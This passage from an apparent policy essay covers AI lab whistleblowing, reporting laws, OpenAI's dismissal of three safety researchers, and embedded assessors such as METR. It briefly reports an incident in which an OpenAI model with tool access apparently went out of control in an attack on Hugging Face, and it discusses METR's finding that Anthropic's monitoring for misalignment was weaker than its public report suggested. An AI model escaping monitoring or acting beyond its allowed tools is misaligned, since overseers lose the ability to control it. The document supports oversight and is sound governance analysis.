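OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, so the employees were right about at least that. This does not prove that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to Yang's (杨) (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* ("OpenAI reportedly had employee warnings before its AI went out of control, but executives chose to ignore them").

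In this case the message got through internally, because the executives read and answered the emails. But the same people were responsible for both safety and the release date. Yang adds that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions. An employee who took a security complaint to senior leadership might therefore have reached the people whose decision was in question.

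No one in this account evaded review, since executives may have had the authority to run the tests as they did. But an employee who reports an actual bypass could get the same answer if the unapproved work is needed for a launch.

### Hotlines and directors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI published in 2024. Staff can go to a manager, the legal team or an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the hotline in June 2024, when the company was also removing terms from its exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised OpenAI.

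That month, current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They asked for an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators then asked OpenAI whether it followed the rules it set for its suppliers, who had to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a safe channel.

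A hotline hides a caller's name, but the caller may still be easy to identify. If only four people knew about an experiment, the person who ran it has three suspects. The hotline also needs to be outside the systems that person can read. Independent security researchers told the New York Times that they had found bugs in OpenAI's systems that let them view employees' internal communications.

Who receives the report matters even more. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about breaches. Reports about that officer's own conduct would go to one or more directors. Every reporting policy needs a similar exception for each person who handles reports, including the chief executive.

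Staff must also be free to contact directors without permission. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the human resources department gave him an official warning for sending the board a memo about the theft of model weights and other secrets. His account, which the blogger thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, gives only his side. OpenAI later dismissed him and said the concerns he raised were not the reason. Whether or not his account is accurate, an employee who expects a warning for writing to the board will probably not write. OpenAI's directors heard about Microsoft's unapproved test in India only because an employee spoke to one of them after a meeting.

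### Whom the law protects

An employee who distrusts everyone inside the company can go to the government, but their legal protection depends on their job, where they work and what they report. The table compares three laws in force with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
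| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Suspected breaches of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
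| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, among other laws | The company, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

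SB 53 gives strong rights to a narrow group of employees. The largest developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not share it with that person. In a lawsuit, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

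But an engineer who works on product features and notices a colleague's unapproved training run may not be in the protected group, because the engineer's job doesn't include assessing catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would still cover the engineer, but only for reporting a suspected breach of the law. Bypassing review may break the law if the lab's published framework required the review, since SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks. If only an internal rule required the review, the bypass is probably lawful.

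The employee could then rely on SB 53 only by pointing to a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A small unapproved experiment would rarely qualify. The employee might reasonably fear a pattern of such experiments, but the law requires a specific danger.

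SB 53 also leaves out contractors, which is a serious gap because labs rely on them to test their models. Tens of thousands of contractors used Anthropic's models while its biological-weapons filters were off, and any of them might have noticed the models answering questions they should have refused. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors who worked on the most serious risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

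New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's older labour law protects more people than California does and covers dangerous conduct even when it is legal. Employees must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as when they reasonably fear physical harm or the destruction of evidence.

The European whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A company or authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. Someone who reported to an authority and got no appropriate response, or who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, may speak publicly and remain protected. The directive also protects many people who aren't employees, but a researcher employed in San Francisco might struggle to enforce it against an American company.

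The federal bill would fill the largest gaps. It covers contractors, and its clause on failing to respond to a danger could have protected the two OpenAI employees if they had taken their emails to Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill would protect only reports of a substantial and specific danger or a breach of federal law, so someone who reported a minor bypass would depend mainly on the lab's own policy.

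### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases for its models.

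CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported OpenAI's statement that day that its investigation had found the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI added on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it or which rules the researchers broke.

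The researchers gave their side in an 8 October letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a September article in The Information about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond their job mandates in dealing with outsiders.

Each also described what the company had told them. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

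Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox. She wrote that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He said OpenAI told him on the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any company secrets and called the dismissals a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment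 to safety* (2026).

OpenAI told NPR that the three dismissed researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that contact with evaluators was at least part of the issue, although the company did not link the dismissals to METR in its comments to Forlini. OpenAI also released an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

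OpenAI and Wang agree that the company had a complaint about her handling of information, and she admits opening the email. They disagree about whether that was an accident and whether there was more to the complaint. The public doesn't even know what Korbak and Balesni allegedly shared. Korbak says the company gave him nothing in writing, and any good reasons it had for not publishing details about former staff would not explain that. METR declined to comment to NPR.

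Both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Someone who followed the usual practice in August could have broken a rule that managers wrote, or began to enforce, in September.

The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the timing of the dismissals, that companies cannot police themselves. On 12 September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Later that month, Brockman signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days later. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it does not show why the company acted. The article's writers also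 help whistleblowers and take a clear position on such disputes.

None of the three is known to have reported a bypass of safety review. But an engineer who wants to report one to an outside evaluator will remember that OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact, and will not know what that contact did wrong.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

Labs have real secrets. A description of how a model was trained could save a competitor months of work, and a list of weaknesses in its safeguards could help an attacker. Evaluators often need this information, so employees have to judge how much to share in each conversation with them. If an employee can be fired for a mistake, the safest choice is to say little.

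SB 53 protects reports to officials, managers and colleagues who can investigate. METR is a private non-profit, so the Act would not protect an employee who reported a bypass to it, even if the same report to the attorney general would have been protected.

A lab can reduce the conflict by placing tighter controls on what evaluators publish than on what staff tell them. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, and checks for secrets before publication. Employees then don't have to guess which details are too sensitive to share. But the evaluators have to keep more secrets, and a leak would do more damage.

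Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Useful rules would list what staff may share freely, name someone who can answer questions about the rest within a day, and require a record of the answers. Anyone accused of sharing too much could then point to the permission. The rules should also state that telling an approved evaluator about a suspected bypass is never a breach of confidentiality.

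### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a lab. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier lab should have embedded assessors, and compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Among other things, they would check whether a lab keeps to its safety practices and commitments.

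Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Sizov's (Сизов) Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access") (2026).

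METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

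OpenAI named four assessors in mid-November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's appointment eased one of the dismissed researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR.

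OpenAI has more assessors, which should bring a wider range of expertise and make it harder for one friendly organisation to sway the overall assessment. Anthropic's terms give METR broader access and limit redaction more tightly. "Confidential information" could cover almost anything inside a lab, so the value of OpenAI's arrangement will depend on how sparingly the company redacts. A delay can also matter a great deal if the assessors have found something that is still happening.

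### Could an assessor find an unsubmitted experiment?

An assessor who reads only safety reports could not see a bypass, because an experiment that was never submitted for review has no report. METR's team at Anthropic has a better chance, since it can talk freely to staff and use internal tools. It is not public whether those tools include the full computing logs and the reviewers' list of approvals. At OpenAI, an assessor whose agreed scope is a particular model or method might have no reason to look at an unrelated computing job.

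Even with every log, six assessors could not check much by hand. If each examined 20 jobs a month at a lab that runs 50,000 a month, they would see 120 in total, and a single unapproved job would have about a 0.24% chance of being among them. If an engineer ran one such job every month for a year, the assessors would still have only about a 3% chance of examining at least one.

Their time also has to cover questions other than whether anyone skipped review. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or around 28 weeks of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews.

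Assessors would do better to test the lab's own system for matching jobs to approvals. They could plant a harmless unapproved job, or take a month's list of unmatched jobs and ask how staff resolved each one. An internal audit team could do the same, but it works for the company, and its findings may never reach the public.

Assessors could also wait for staff to tell them about a bypass. An assessor who sits in the office and eats lunch with the engineers is easier to approach than a regulator, and may hear about an experiment that would not look suspicious in any log. This only works if staff know they will not lose their jobs for talking to the assessor.

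### What the withheld evidence changed

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that people did not intend. METR reviewed this conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

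METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report might have reached the same conclusion as METR about the overall risk, but would have trusted the monitoring too much. For anyone worried about bypasses, misjudging the monitoring matters more than misjudging the overall risk, because a lab often depends on monitoring to notice work that its reviewers never saw.

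A second case shows a smaller difference between the public and private versions of a report. Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it was not false.

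METR published its own assessment of the speed-up on 5 November. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. This was much broader than the redaction categories it announced in October, perhaps because the project had begun two months earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

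That may well be true, since details of how a lab speeds up its research would interest every competitor. Readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion. They can do so more confidently because METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the right to disclose redactions, readers would have trouble telling a report with its main evidence removed from a complete one.

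### The case against wider access

Anyone given access to a lab's systems could leak its secrets or have their account stolen. Security specialists want labs to give fewer people access to sensitive systems, but embedded assessors increase the number. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn the secrets that each company most wants to keep from the other. Separate teams would reduce this risk, but METR would lose some of the benefit of comparing the two labs.

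Assessors can also come to see the lab's problems as the lab sees them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

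METR's later reports are some evidence against capture, because an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's risk report far from adequate or told readers that the company had removed most of the key evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften a criticism without noticing if it depends on a lab's goodwill for access.

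Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. METR can publish a warning but cannot stop an experiment. In the Macchiarini case, Karolinska's vice-chancellor overruled the outside reviewer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would be harder to remove, but the government would have to find enough qualified people, and political pressure might replace commercial pressure.

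The security objection is strongest when assessors need to understand how a model works, but they need much less information to find a bypass. A list of who ran each job, when, on which model and under which approval number would let them check whether anyone had reviewed each job. It would not reveal the weights, the training methods or the results. The number of chips could be sensitive, but a lab could give it as a range. An assessor who finds a job without an approval can ask the managers about it, and take the matter to the directors or a regulator if the managers will not explain it.
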